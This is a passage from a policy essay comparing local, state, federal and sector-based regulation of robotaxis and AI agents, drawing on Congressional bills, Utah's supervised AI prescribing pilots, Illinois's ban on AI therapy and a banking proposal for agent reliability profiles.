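The usual authority for this argument is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". According to Teaching American History, the case concerned an Oklahoma law that required a licence to sell ice and let the state refuse one to a newcomer if the existing supply was adequate. The Court sided with the newcomer and barred enforcement of the law. Brandeis's phrase still became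 famous, and *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) recounts how lawyers and judges have since used it to defend state policies ranging from medical marijuana to jury trials.

Oklahoma's experiment protected established ice sellers from competition, much as a cap on robotaxis might protect taxi drivers. An experiment can be worth running even when its sponsors have an interest in the result, but that interest is a reason to ask who will measure the result. Brandeis was writing about states, which, unlike cities, have powers of their own under the Constitution.

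There is some tension between this argument and the argument from fit. The economists Callander and Harstad (2012) pointed out in slides for a talk, *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, that Brandeis's claim assumes that states have similar preferences, so that an experiment in one is useful to all. Fresno will learn little from San Diego's trial if the two cities want very different things. If they want the same things, the trial is informative, but they have less need for separate rules. The two arguments are compatible only where cities agree on what counts as a good result, such as fewer blocked ambulances, but differ in how much they would give up for it.

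### AI localism

Some researchers would extend the case for cities to AI in general. Stefaan Verhulst and Mona Sloane, of the GovLab, a research centre at New York University, named this view "AI localism" in a 2020 essay, reprinted in The Financial Express as *Realising 'AI localism' potential*. They argued that national AI strategies were mostly business plans for competing with other countries and had neglected regulation, and that cities were stepping in. They credited local government with "immediacy and proximity", saying that policymakers who work within a small area understand the trade-offs better and can correct a policy when they see its effects.

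In one example from housing, the landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn planned to replace keys with facial recognition. The tenants' association blocked the plan with help from academics and campaign groups. The tenants did not need a robotaxi-style operating permit, or any city rule on AI, to win. The case was local because the people affected lived in the same housing complex and could organise.

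Marcucci, Kalkar and Verhulst, in *AI Localism in Practice*, define AI localism broadly as the actions local decision-makers take to govern AI within a city or community. They sort these actions into seven kinds: principles, procurement, public engagement, laws, oversight, transparency and education. Most of these kinds concern AI that a city buys or uses itself, as when San Francisco barred its own police and agencies from using facial recognition. A city that decides what its police may use is acting as an employer and customer. It needs a different sort of authority to tell a private landlord what an AI letting agent may do, so a long list of local AI policies supports that authority less than it seems to.

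Supporters of AI localism acknowledge its risks. Verhulst and Sloane warned that tight local networks can lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulated come to control the regulator, and that uncoordinated policies can hold back innovation. They also praised a civic coalition in Toronto, where Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned to install sensors. In response to the coalition, the company had agreed to follow six guidelines for "responsible artificial intelligence". The project collapsed in May 2020, amid the pandemic and public distrust over who would see the data. Marcucci and colleagues cite it as a warning that local governance of AI is not always good governance. They also consider strong state and national policy necessary, with local rules for particular uses.

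### Whether anyone compares the results

Cities learn little from experiments that nobody compares. The GovLab's *AI Localism in Action* (2025) acknowledges that local AI initiatives are "rarely monitored or shared across jurisdictions".

A deeper problem is that local governments may have little incentive to run useful experiments. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models districts with different preferences, each of which chooses whether to try a new policy and which one to try. Every district is tempted to wait for others to go first, because it can learn from their results without experimenting itself. As a group, the districts would do best to try similar policies, since most of them could then use the results. In the model, however, each district chooses a policy its neighbours would not want to copy, so that they cannot rely on its experiment instead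 of running their own.

A city council seems more likely to be tempted to wait for others to go first, particularly if it has few staff, than to deliberately design a robotaxi permit that is useless to the next town. But councils that write their rules separately may unintentionally run trials that can't be compared. Suppose one city caps the fleet, another bans driving at night and a third charges by the mile. If traffic improves in only one of them, the cause could be the rule or something else about the city.

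Supporters of local control reply that shared reporting would solve this. The GovLab maintains a public repository of local AI policies, with more than 100 case studies. It can give cities ideas, but it doesn't show which rules worked. NACTO's five data items would help more with that, especially if every city collected them in the same form. Cities and transport companies have already developed a free standard for this, the Mobility Data Specification, which leaves out personally identifiable information. With such data, researchers could compare how well caps and mileage fees reduce the miles robotaxis drive empty.

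Companies have little reason to share this information. NACTO expects them to withhold most of it without a formal requirement, which some states bar cities from imposing. Good local experiments may therefore depend on a reporting rule from the state or national government. Reporting also doesn't encourage cities to go first. The more easily a city can see its neighbours' results, the more it gains by waiting, and in Callander and Harstad's model the districts prefer to limit transparency for that reason. This may matter less for robotaxis than for most policies, because the companies choose where to launch, and a city with several hundred driverless cars on its streets has reason to act whether or not other cities can learn from its results.

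Callander and Harstad's remedy is for a central government to impose a common policy after the districts have experimented. Each district then has a reason to try a policy with wide appeal, hoping it will become the common one. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), Callander describes the ideal as a "clumsy central government", which can't dictate much but can nudge the states in the same direction. This is a good argument for letting cities try their own rules now, while so little is known. It doesn't support a permanent veto, because the trials are only worth running if a state or national government eventually acts on the results.

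## The case for one rule across a state or country

Callander would have a central government step in after local governments have tried their own rules. Many supporters of a single state or national rule want it sooner, because they think separate local rules do harm from the start. They would let cities keep ordinary traffic powers but not decide whether driverless cars may operate there.

### Trips that cross city lines

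Los Angeles County contains 88 cities, and a half-hour drive can pass through five or six of them. If each city had a veto, a robotaxi company would need approval from every city along the route before it could offer the trip. If six cities decided independently and each had a 90 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all six would agree is about 53 percent. Many trips could therefore be unavailable even in a region where most cities welcome robotaxis.

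A city that refuses autonomous agents also harms people who live outside it. A blind person in the next town may lose a driverless ride to a hospital in that city, and has no vote there. The case for local control relies on councils answering to their own voters, which gives them little reason to consider this loss.

Supporters of national rules make the same argument about trucks. The office of Rep. Fong, a California Republican who wrote provisions on driverless trucks, counts 35 states that allow some testing or deployment and complains that others have restrictive or conflicting rules. A truck driving from Los Angeles to Dallas has to satisfy the rules of four states.

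The argument for one rule is stronger for cars passing through a city than for cars serving it. A state could guarantee robotaxis passage through every city and still let each city decide where they may stop for passengers. Human drivers already cope with parking rules that change from street to street.

### Who can judge a driving system

To judge for itself whether a robotaxi drives safely, a city would have to examine the car's sensors and backup systems, the hazards its engineers considered and the level of risk they accepted. Few cities employ anyone who can do this. Those that do would mostly repeat one another's work, since the same software drives in all of them. California's freeway order, for instance, led Waymo to leave freeways in three other states, even though regulators there had not investigated.

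This is a good reason to have one well-staffed body judge driving skill, but it applies only if the higher body does the judging. The main bill in Congress would not require it to do so before a car goes on sale.

### The argument from delay

If robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, every month of delay allows crashes that the robotaxis would have avoided. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blames the delay on an industry that profits from injuries, but the same reasoning applies to a city that refuses the cars.

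In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated how many lives could be saved by allowing driverless cars sooner. They modelled many possible futures for American roads and, in each, compared allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. The earlier start saved more lives in most of these futures, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. But Kalra and Groves assumed the cars were already somewhat safer than people.

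Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues tested that assumption for Waymo in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025). The cars drove those miles with nobody behind the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from federally required reports and sorted them into 11 types. For the human benchmark, they used police-reported crashes on the same kinds of road in the same areas, and raised the number of injury crashes to account for unreported ones.

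| Outcome | Waymo's rate compared with the human benchmark |
|---|---|
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval: 87 to 99) |
| Intersection crashes in which an airbag deployed | 91 percent lower (76 to 98) |
| Crashes that injured pedestrians | 92 percent lower |
| Crashes that injured cyclists | 82 percent lower |
| Crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death | 85 percent lower |

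Waymo's cars did not do significantly worse than the benchmark in any of the 11 types. Serious crashes are rare, so the last figure is less certain than the others.

Waymo paid for the study, employs its authors and supplied the mileage. But outsiders can check the crash counts against the federal reports, and the airbag result does not depend on estimates of unreported crashes. An error large enough to erase a 91 percent difference seems unlikely.

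The study has important gaps. It covers only surface streets, so it has no bearing on the freeway failures of November 2026. It can't compare death rates on their own because road deaths are too rare, at a little more than one per 100 million miles in the United States. It also leaves out harm from blocked roads. If a patient dies because a stalled robotaxi delayed an ambulance, the study doesn't count the death, because there was no crash. Finally, it covers only Waymo. The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on city streets is strong, but it doesn't show that another company's cars are.

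The harm from a single city's refusal depends on how much human driving robotaxis would replace. If a city has *H* serious crashes a year, robotaxis replace a share *s* of human driving, and they cut the crash rate by a fraction *r*, the city avoids roughly *H* × *s* × *r* crashes a year. An imaginary city with 200 serious crashes, a 3 percent share and an 85 percent reduction would avoid about five a year, a real benefit that it would lose if the council refused. But a robotaxi that replaces a bus trip or circles empty does not add to *s*. Rules about kerbs or data would hardly change the number of crashes avoided, so the argument that local control delays safety benefits applies mainly to vetoes, long permit queues and tight fleet caps.

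### The driverless-vehicle bills in Congress

The leading proposal for cars is the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced on 5 February. Latta presented the bill as a way to fill gaps in safety rules, according to *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026). The bill would require a safety case for every automated driving system. Once a manufacturer had one, no state or "political subdivision of a State", which includes a city, could prohibit the manufacturer "in whole or in part" from making the vehicle, selling it or introducing it into interstate commerce.

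The clause covers making and selling cars but does not mention driving them, so lawyers could dispute how far it would apply within a city. Sidley Austin's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* nonetheless says it would stop states and cities from restricting vehicles with a compliant safety case. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* quotes Adam Raviv, a Sidley Austin lawyer, as writing that the bill would "slice that patchwork to tatters".

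The bill also preserves state and local authority over traffic laws and congestion management. A replacement text from Representative Gus Bilirakis, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), would add protection for local powers over how vehicles operate, as long as those powers are unrelated to the design, construction or performance of the driving system.

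A city could almost certainly keep its turn bans and kerb rules under either text. A cap on all ride-hailing cars, with or without a driver, would have a good chance of surviving as a way to manage congestion. A ban on driverless cars, or a rule requiring a human monitor like the one Minneapolis tried to pass, would be much harder to defend because both rest on a view of how the driving system performs.

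Cities would also lose the power to demand crash reports from manufacturers. The reports would go to a national database, which state and local agencies could consult under confidentiality rules. This clause probably wouldn't affect California's SB 1246, which calls for monthly figures on stoppages, since most stoppages involve no crash.

The bill would add less expert judgement than its supporters' argument suggests. The manufacturer would write the safety case, assess the risk itself and give the document to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration if the agency asked. American car makers already certify their own vehicles in much the same way. But California's DMV reviews a safety case before it issues a permit, so the bill could replace a regulator's advance check with the company's own.

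On 10 February, members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 12–11 to advance the bill. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, but still expected a bipartisan law eventually. The committee had not reached bipartisan agreement by June, and the bill had not become law by early December.

The 2026 surface transportation bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, has wider support but a narrower scope. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the House transportation committee approved it 62–2 on 22 May. Despite the alert's title, the full House had not yet passed the bill. Its provisions on automated driving cover commercial motor vehicles in interstate commerce. Federal law generally limits that term to heavy trucks, vehicles with hazardous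 loads and those built for more than eight paying passengers, so the provisions don't cover an ordinary robotaxi.

The bill would apply existing federal preemption of state truck-safety laws to driverless trucks. Sidley Austin's *The BUILD America 250 Act* calls this preemption narrow. It could still affect a city that required a driver in every heavy truck, because the existing statute treats city ordinances as state law.

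In November, public transport campaigners petitioned the committee to drop the bill. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee from January, had said it would not start from scratch. Any bill still pending when the new Congress begins in January will have to be reintroduced.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

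In May 2025, the US House passed the broadest recent proposal, a ten-year moratorium on most state and local regulation of AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. It would have stopped cities from enforcing rules on software agents, such as AI letting agents. The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill that July by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. In it, he directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. The White House promised to spare state laws against fraud and laws protecting consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report.

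The order does not cancel any law. It targets states, so it reaches cities only indirectly, for example if a court strikes down a state law on grounds that would also defeat a similar city ordinance. In June, the Associated Press found no sign that the White House had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money. Broadband Breakfast's later *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) mentions a Justice Department suit over Colorado's AI Act. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced that act with a weaker one.

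Congress has moved towards a narrower kind of preemption. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft exempted laws on the use or deployment of models. A rule on how a landlord in the city uses an AI letting agent would therefore survive.

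In July, the two introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, which concerns catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. Obernolte argued that it would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Unlike the executive order, the bill mentions political subdivisions. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that states and their subdivisions could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing or incident reporting, but could still regulate deployers and users.

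That division works well for the letting agent, because the landlord who deploys it is usually not the company that trained the model. It is less clear when one company does both. If courts read "developer" broadly, they might treat a city rule requiring such a company to report its agent's failures as a rule on incident reporting. But the act concerns catastrophic risk, so a rule about wrongly rejected tenants should be safe.

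| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on city rules about the use of agents |
|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act | Not law; no bipartisan agreement in committee by June | Would threaten bans on driverless cars and end local crash-reporting duties; traffic rules stay |
| BUILD America 250 Act | Not law; approved in committee in May | Could override city rules on driverless trucks; ordinary robotaxis fall outside it |
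| Executive order of December 2025 | In force | No direct effect; a court ruling against a state could threaten similar city rules |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft; part of it became the FRONTIER Act | None on rules about use or deployment |
| FRONTIER Act | Not law; sponsors are rewriting it | Little, since rules for deployers and users stay |

House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). For now, a city's power over software agents depends far more on its state than on the federal government.

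### How cities, counties and EPIC reply

The National Association of Counties and the National League of Cities both opposed the 2025 moratorium. Local governments object most strongly when Congress proposes to remove their rules without replacing them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, made a similar point about the June draft, telling Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

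Some cities support national rules. In July 2026, Mayor Daniel Lurie of San Francisco, who had promoted Waymo's growth there, backed a bill in Congress to regulate how driverless cars behave around emergency crews. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city's transit and public safety officials also supported the bill. San Diego's council later took a similar position in a resolution. Both cities would accept a federal duty on the companies, which is different from accepting a federal limit on their own powers.

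The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, mainly disputes who has the authority to preempt state laws. Its director, Alan Butler, argues that a president cannot "eliminate" them. When the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, suggested in July that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules and are therefore preempted, EPIC answered that the agency has no power to preempt them. These are strong objections to the executive order, but they would not apply to an act of Congress. EPIC's other complaint, that the White House's proposals for such an act, published in March, were "light on protection", would still apply.

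State governments are in an awkward position because they may ask the federal government for room to experiment while refusing the same request from their own cities. If the problems caused by differing local rules justify a statewide rule for robotaxis, they are also a reason for a national one. A state can answer that it has the staff to judge a driving system and its cities do not, but that answer applies only to rules that need such expertise.

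### Floors and ceilings

Congress, like a state, can set either a floor or a ceiling for local rules. Suppose Congress required robotaxi companies to report blocked roads once a month. San Diego could still demand weekly reports if that rule were a floor, but the city would have to accept monthly ones if it were a ceiling. A ceiling lets a company follow one rule everywhere, while a floor guarantees every resident some protection but may leave the company with a different rule in each city.

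Congress can also leave a subject alone, as the SELF DRIVE Act would with traffic law. But the bill would set a ceiling on what states and cities may require before a car goes on sale, much as Texas does for its cities' robotaxi rules. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the June AI draft would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. By 19 November, Trahan was calling for "floor preemption" in the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, this would let the act override weaker state laws while leaving more protective ones in force.

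Someone must then decide which laws are more protective. That is easy for reporting rules, because weekly reports are plainly stricter than monthly ones, but much harder for a ban on robotaxis at night. The city might say the ban protects pedestrians and people trying to sleep. Waymo could cite the crash figures above and answer that the ban leaves more passengers with tired or drunk drivers. A court would have to weigh the safety evidence, although supporters of a national rule want experts to do that. A floor therefore works best for duties that a city can simply add to, such as reporting, insurance or wheelchair access, and works badly for deciding whether the cars may run at all.

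## The case for control by sector

City, state and federal rules on robotaxis are defined by territory, whereas sector regulators, such as medical boards and bank supervisors, each oversee a type of activity. Supporters of control by sector want these regulators to decide, task by task, what an AI agent may do, and see little reason for those decisions to change at a city boundary.

### Why the task matters

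The danger from a robotaxi depends partly on the street, but a wrong prescription does the same harm in Provo as in Salt Lake City, because the harm depends on the drug, the dose and the patient. Similarly, the harm from a bad loan depends on its terms and the borrower's income. The same AI model can write a birthday card and renew a prescription for heart medicine, so a town's rule on "AI" in general would be too strict for the first task or too lax for the second.

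Some tasks are riskier because their results are hard to undo. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, note that human approval does not make an action easier to reverse. A payment is just as hard to recover if a manager approved it. They argue that an agent with less supervision should have narrower powers. An authority following this advice must know which actions in a trade are hard to undo. A medical board already knows this about drugs and a bank supervisor about loans, but a city council would have to learn it.

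Sector regulators also have experience dividing up work, since they already decide what nurses, pharmacists and doctors may each do. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, calls setting and revising such boundaries "our core expertise".

But a regulator can know a task well and still not know how well a machine must perform it. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, who asked whether 95, 80 or 70 percent accuracy would be good enough for software that detects sepsis, and said nobody knows. Utah is trying to find out by letting AI systems do a few medical tasks under supervision that loosens in stages.

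### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

Nolla's proposal first had to pass a review. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office examines a proposal itself, then consults outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience, including members of the relevant boards. The company must also give the office a working version to test and attack.

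Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Division of Professional Licensing then signed a contract with the company, Nolla (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The contract exempts Nolla from certain state rules for twelve months, but only for the service in its proposal. Nolla's terms of use may not disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output.

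ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains how the service works. An adult in Utah supplies facial images and clinical information. The software chooses from a short list of treatment plans approved in advance, all of them for creams and other topical products. It cannot prescribe pills, treat severe acne or invent a treatment of its own. A physician's part then depends on the stage:

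| Patients | What the AI may do | What a physician does |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Propose a prescription | Approves each one before the patient receives it |
| Up to the 500th | Issue a prescription | Reviews prescriptions afterwards, every day |
| After that | Issue a prescription | Reviews a sample every week |

These limits define a permitted domain by place (Utah), time (one year) and activity (prescribing from the list). The list stays the same from stage to stage, but the AI goes from proposing prescriptions to issuing them. Each stage produces a record of physicians' judgements, which the state can use to decide whether the next stage is safe. Nolla cannot add a drug to the list by itself, because all the parties must sign any change to the proposal.

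The early stages can reveal common faults but not rare ones. If physicians find no dangerous prescription among the first *n* patients, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 3/*n*, which is 3 percent after 100 patients and 0.6 percent after 500. A fault that harms one patient in 10,000 would probably not appear. That risk may be acceptable for acne cream, which rarely does serious harm, but not for a blood thinner. The right number of supervised cases therefore depends on the drug, which is a reason to let a medical regulator set it.

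Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. It is hard to judge safety from that figure without knowing what the disagreements were about, because a missed skin cancer matters much more than a difference over which cream to prescribe.

Utah can relax only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the system might count as a medical device under federal law and need review by the Food and Drug Administration. If it does, Nolla has to stay within both the state's limits and the agency's.

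### Prescription renewals

Utah began with the easier task of renewing prescriptions doctors had already written. Its pilot with the company Doctronic started in January 2026. According to TownLift's *Utah’s new health pilot puts AI in charge of some prescription refills* (2026), the AI system checks that the patient is physically in Utah, retrieves the prescription history and asks screening questions. If the answers raise no concern, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. The pilot covers about 190 drugs but excludes pain medicines, drugs for attention disorders and injections.

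Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and about 10 percent at random after that. A 10 percent sample misses a single wrong renewal nine times out of ten. But if one fault affects 20 patients, the sample has about an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them. Sampling is a reasonable way to catch faults that repeat, as software faults often do, though some patients will receive the wrong drug before the fault is caught.

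Tanner reports that in November, ten months after the launch, a practitioner was still authorising every request. The permitted domain had not widened. Utah's medical licensing board had recommended in April that the state suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, but the state continued it.

Utah's AI office, skilled at redrawing professional boundaries, and a state board skilled in medicine could both claim expertise, but they reached different conclusions. Their disagreement is a problem for the claim that sector regulators know best.

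A third pilot, in which the company Legion renews psychiatric medicines, has an explicit pass mark. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to agree with more than 98 percent of the first 250 decisions, which they review before the prescriptions go out, and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Legion could fail the first test with five disagreements and the second with ten. This is the clearest case in Utah of a domain that widens with evidence, because each step depends on how often physicians agree with the decisions and not just on the number of patients.

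Utah may soon put the distinction between these stages into law. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a post on a physician's blog, describes a draft bill that the AI office posted on 24 November. Under the draft, a review is "meaningful" only if a licensed provider examines the output for that patient before it takes effect. Checking a sample does not count, and neither does approval by a clinician with too little time to judge. Systems that act without such a review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, which Nolla's AI would need from its 101st patient onward.

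### The Illinois ban on AI therapy

Illinois has banned AI outright from conducting therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, talk with clients as a therapist would, or detect clients' emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

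Therapists may still use AI to schedule appointments, send bills and keep notes. They need the client's written consent to record or transcribe a session for the software. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which also licenses therapists, can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

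The department does not appear to have announced any fines, but the Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the AI counselling app Ash had stopped serving people in Illinois. In a message shown to them in the app, Ash's maker complained that the act banned apps like Ash but left the chatbots it was meant to target free to cause harm. The company had an interest in saying so, but the complaint has some merit. An app that calls itself a therapist is easy to identify, but someone who tells a general chatbot about their depression may get much the same conversation without anyone having offered therapy.

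A ban also produces no evidence about whether the AI would have worked. In Illinois's defence, therapy is much harder to check in stages than acne treatment. A physician can compare a prescription with a photograph in a minute, but the harm from bad therapy may take months to appear, and a mistake may kill a patient in crisis. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots limits them rather than banning them, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Control by sector therefore does not guarantee uniformity, since the two states apply different rules to the same task.

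### California's courts

A sector can also limit AI according to the setting. The Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, required every court that had not banned generative AI to adopt a policy on it by December 2025. The policy must forbid court staff from entering confidential information into public AI systems and require them to take reasonable steps to check that the AI's output is accurate. The rule binds judges only in work other than deciding cases. For decisions, the council offers guidance instead, partly to protect judicial independence.

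Each county's trial court may still ban the technology for its own staff, so California combines a statewide minimum with local choice within a single sector. This is easier for courts than it would be for medicine, because a court is restricting its own employees rather than companies that serve the public.

### Agent Reliability Profiles

Banks need a more detailed way to describe a domain, because a financial agent may have dozens of tools and thousands of customers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, proposes one. Its lead author, Mike Hsu, used to head the agency that supervises America's national banks.

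Hsu and colleagues would give each agent a written claim about the limits within which it works reliably. They write its scope as

S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

*T* is how much the agent does alone, on a scale from 0 to 4. *O* is the agent's operational design domain (ODD), which covers the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the actions the agent may and may not take, and *C* is the set of controls on it, such as spending caps and human approval.

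One example is an agent that sorts alerts about suspicious transactions in retail accounts. It may read case files, draft a narrative and recommend a decision, but it may not close a case, freeze an account or contact a customer. Its domain includes customers who split up deposits to avoid notice, but excludes terrorist financing and other jurisdictions. The claim lasts a month, or until someone materially changes the model, the tools or the controls.

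The agent must also notice when a request falls outside its domain, and then stop, refuse or pass it to a person. An agent that does market research, for instance, should refuse to handle a margin call, a demand that an investor put up more money. If it handles the call anyway, the claim about its domain is false. A bank can test the claim by giving the agent requests from just inside and just outside the boundary.

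The three grades of evidence are the bank's own account, the bank's own tests, and tests by a qualified outsider. A profile's overall grade is the lowest grade among its four parts, so well-tested controls cannot make up for an untested domain. Hsu and colleagues also look at whether human approval is real. If staff approve everything by reflex, the agent is classed as acting without approval. The same check would be useful in Utah, where a physician could in principle approve Nolla's first 100 prescriptions without reading them.

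The draft contains no test results. Hsu and colleagues plan to try the profiles on real deployments, so the proposal does not yet show how reliably agents detect when a task falls outside their domain. The proposal also has no legal force. In April 2026, the US federal banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on how banks should manage model risk. American bank supervisors know lending well, but they have so far used that knowledge less than the case for sector control would suggest.

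### Agents that cross sectors

A general-purpose agent may help one person with a rash, a tax form and a lease within an hour. Giving it a separate regulator for each request looks unworkable, and a single conversation may not divide neatly into requests.

Defenders of sector control can reply that permissions should attach to tasks, and that one agent can hold many at once. A person who is both a nurse and an estate agent already lives under two sets of rules without much confusion. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes task-based permissions within medicine, classifying each pairing of a task and an action on a five-level scale from providing information to managing care. A system could be free to explain a drug but need a doctor's approval to order it.

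The reply works well for actions that go through a separate system, such as a prescription sent to a pharmacy or a payment sent through a bank, because the pharmacy or bank can check for permission. It works less well for advice, which doesn't go through such a system. Several agents may also combine steps that each look harmless. Hsu and colleagues give the example of one agent that retrieves data, another that prepares a transaction and a third that submits it. They want banks to test the whole chain for this reason, and to set software limits on what any agent built on a shared platform can do.

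Other activities have no regulator of their own. No one needs a license to offer companionship, so an AI companion that gives harmful encouragement may break no sector's rules until it claims to offer therapy. General law covers part of the gap. For example, Utah's 2024 act on AI confirmed that consumer protection law still applies when a business uses AI. A legislature could also create a new regulator, or a state or city could make rules for whatever remains, as some cities have done for software used in hiring and in setting rents. Control by sector therefore needs a territorial government to cover the activities that sector regulators don't.

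### Licensed professions and their competitors

Professionals who license their own competitors have a reason to keep them out. In the 2000s, North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, told people without a dental licence to stop whitening teeth. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that such a board was not immune from antitrust law unless the state actively supervised it. Doctors could use a medical board against AI in the same way, and patients who have no doctor to see would lose the most.

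The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has written a model state law to prevent this. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), the law would license companies as AI health care providers, some of them with no human supervision of individual cases. If a state failed to decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a provisional license based on its own sworn statement. No other licensing board could restrict reliance on the service. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed.

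The model law favours AI companies in their competition with doctors, so it would replace the risk that doctors control the regulator with the risk that AI companies do. It would cap some damages for companies in its trial programme, and any rule that materially narrowed what an AI provider may do would need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board chosen by the governor.

The American Medical Association distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. Its October 2026 framework would authorise an AI system for a defined clinical function once evidence supports that use. This is close to what Utah does and narrower than Cicero's licence. The association represents doctors, so its preference for the narrower licence is no surprise, but the argument for it is sound, because good results with acne are not evidence that a system can handle chest pain.

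Utah lets its medical board advise but not veto, which reduces the risk that doctors will use the board to protect their own interests. But the state can also override the board when the board is right. Outsiders cannot tell from the April dispute whether the board was protecting patients or doctors' fees. Published figures on how often physicians reject the AI's decisions, and why, would help settle this. Legion already has to send the state monthly reports on agreement rates and harm to patients.

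### Debt after an illness

Consider an imaginary woman in Salt Lake City who comes home from hospital with a $9,000 bill, a late credit card payment and a month's unpaid rent. She asks an AI agent what to pay first. A good answer involves several sectors, and most of them depend on where she lives:

| Part of the answer | Who governs it | What depends on place |
|---|---|---|
| Whether her insurer should have paid | State insurance regulators, or federal ones for many employers' plans | The state's rules on coverage and appeals |
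| Easier terms on the credit card | Bank supervisors | Fairly little |
| Bargaining with creditors for a fee | State licensing bodies in many states | Whether the agent's operator needs a licence |
| Whether to file for bankruptcy | Courts and the legal profession | How much property she could keep |
| Whether to stop taking an expensive medicine | Medical regulators | Whether an AI may act on the answer |
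| The unpaid rent | Often no sector regulator | Eviction law, and any city help with rent |

Suppose the agent gets most of this right but advises her to save money by skipping a heart medicine. The mistake is medical, though she asked about money, and a bank supervisor who tested the agent might never have looked for it. Unless the sector regulators agreed that a debt agent should recognise a medical question, she would be protected only in the parts of the conversation that fit a regulator's sector.

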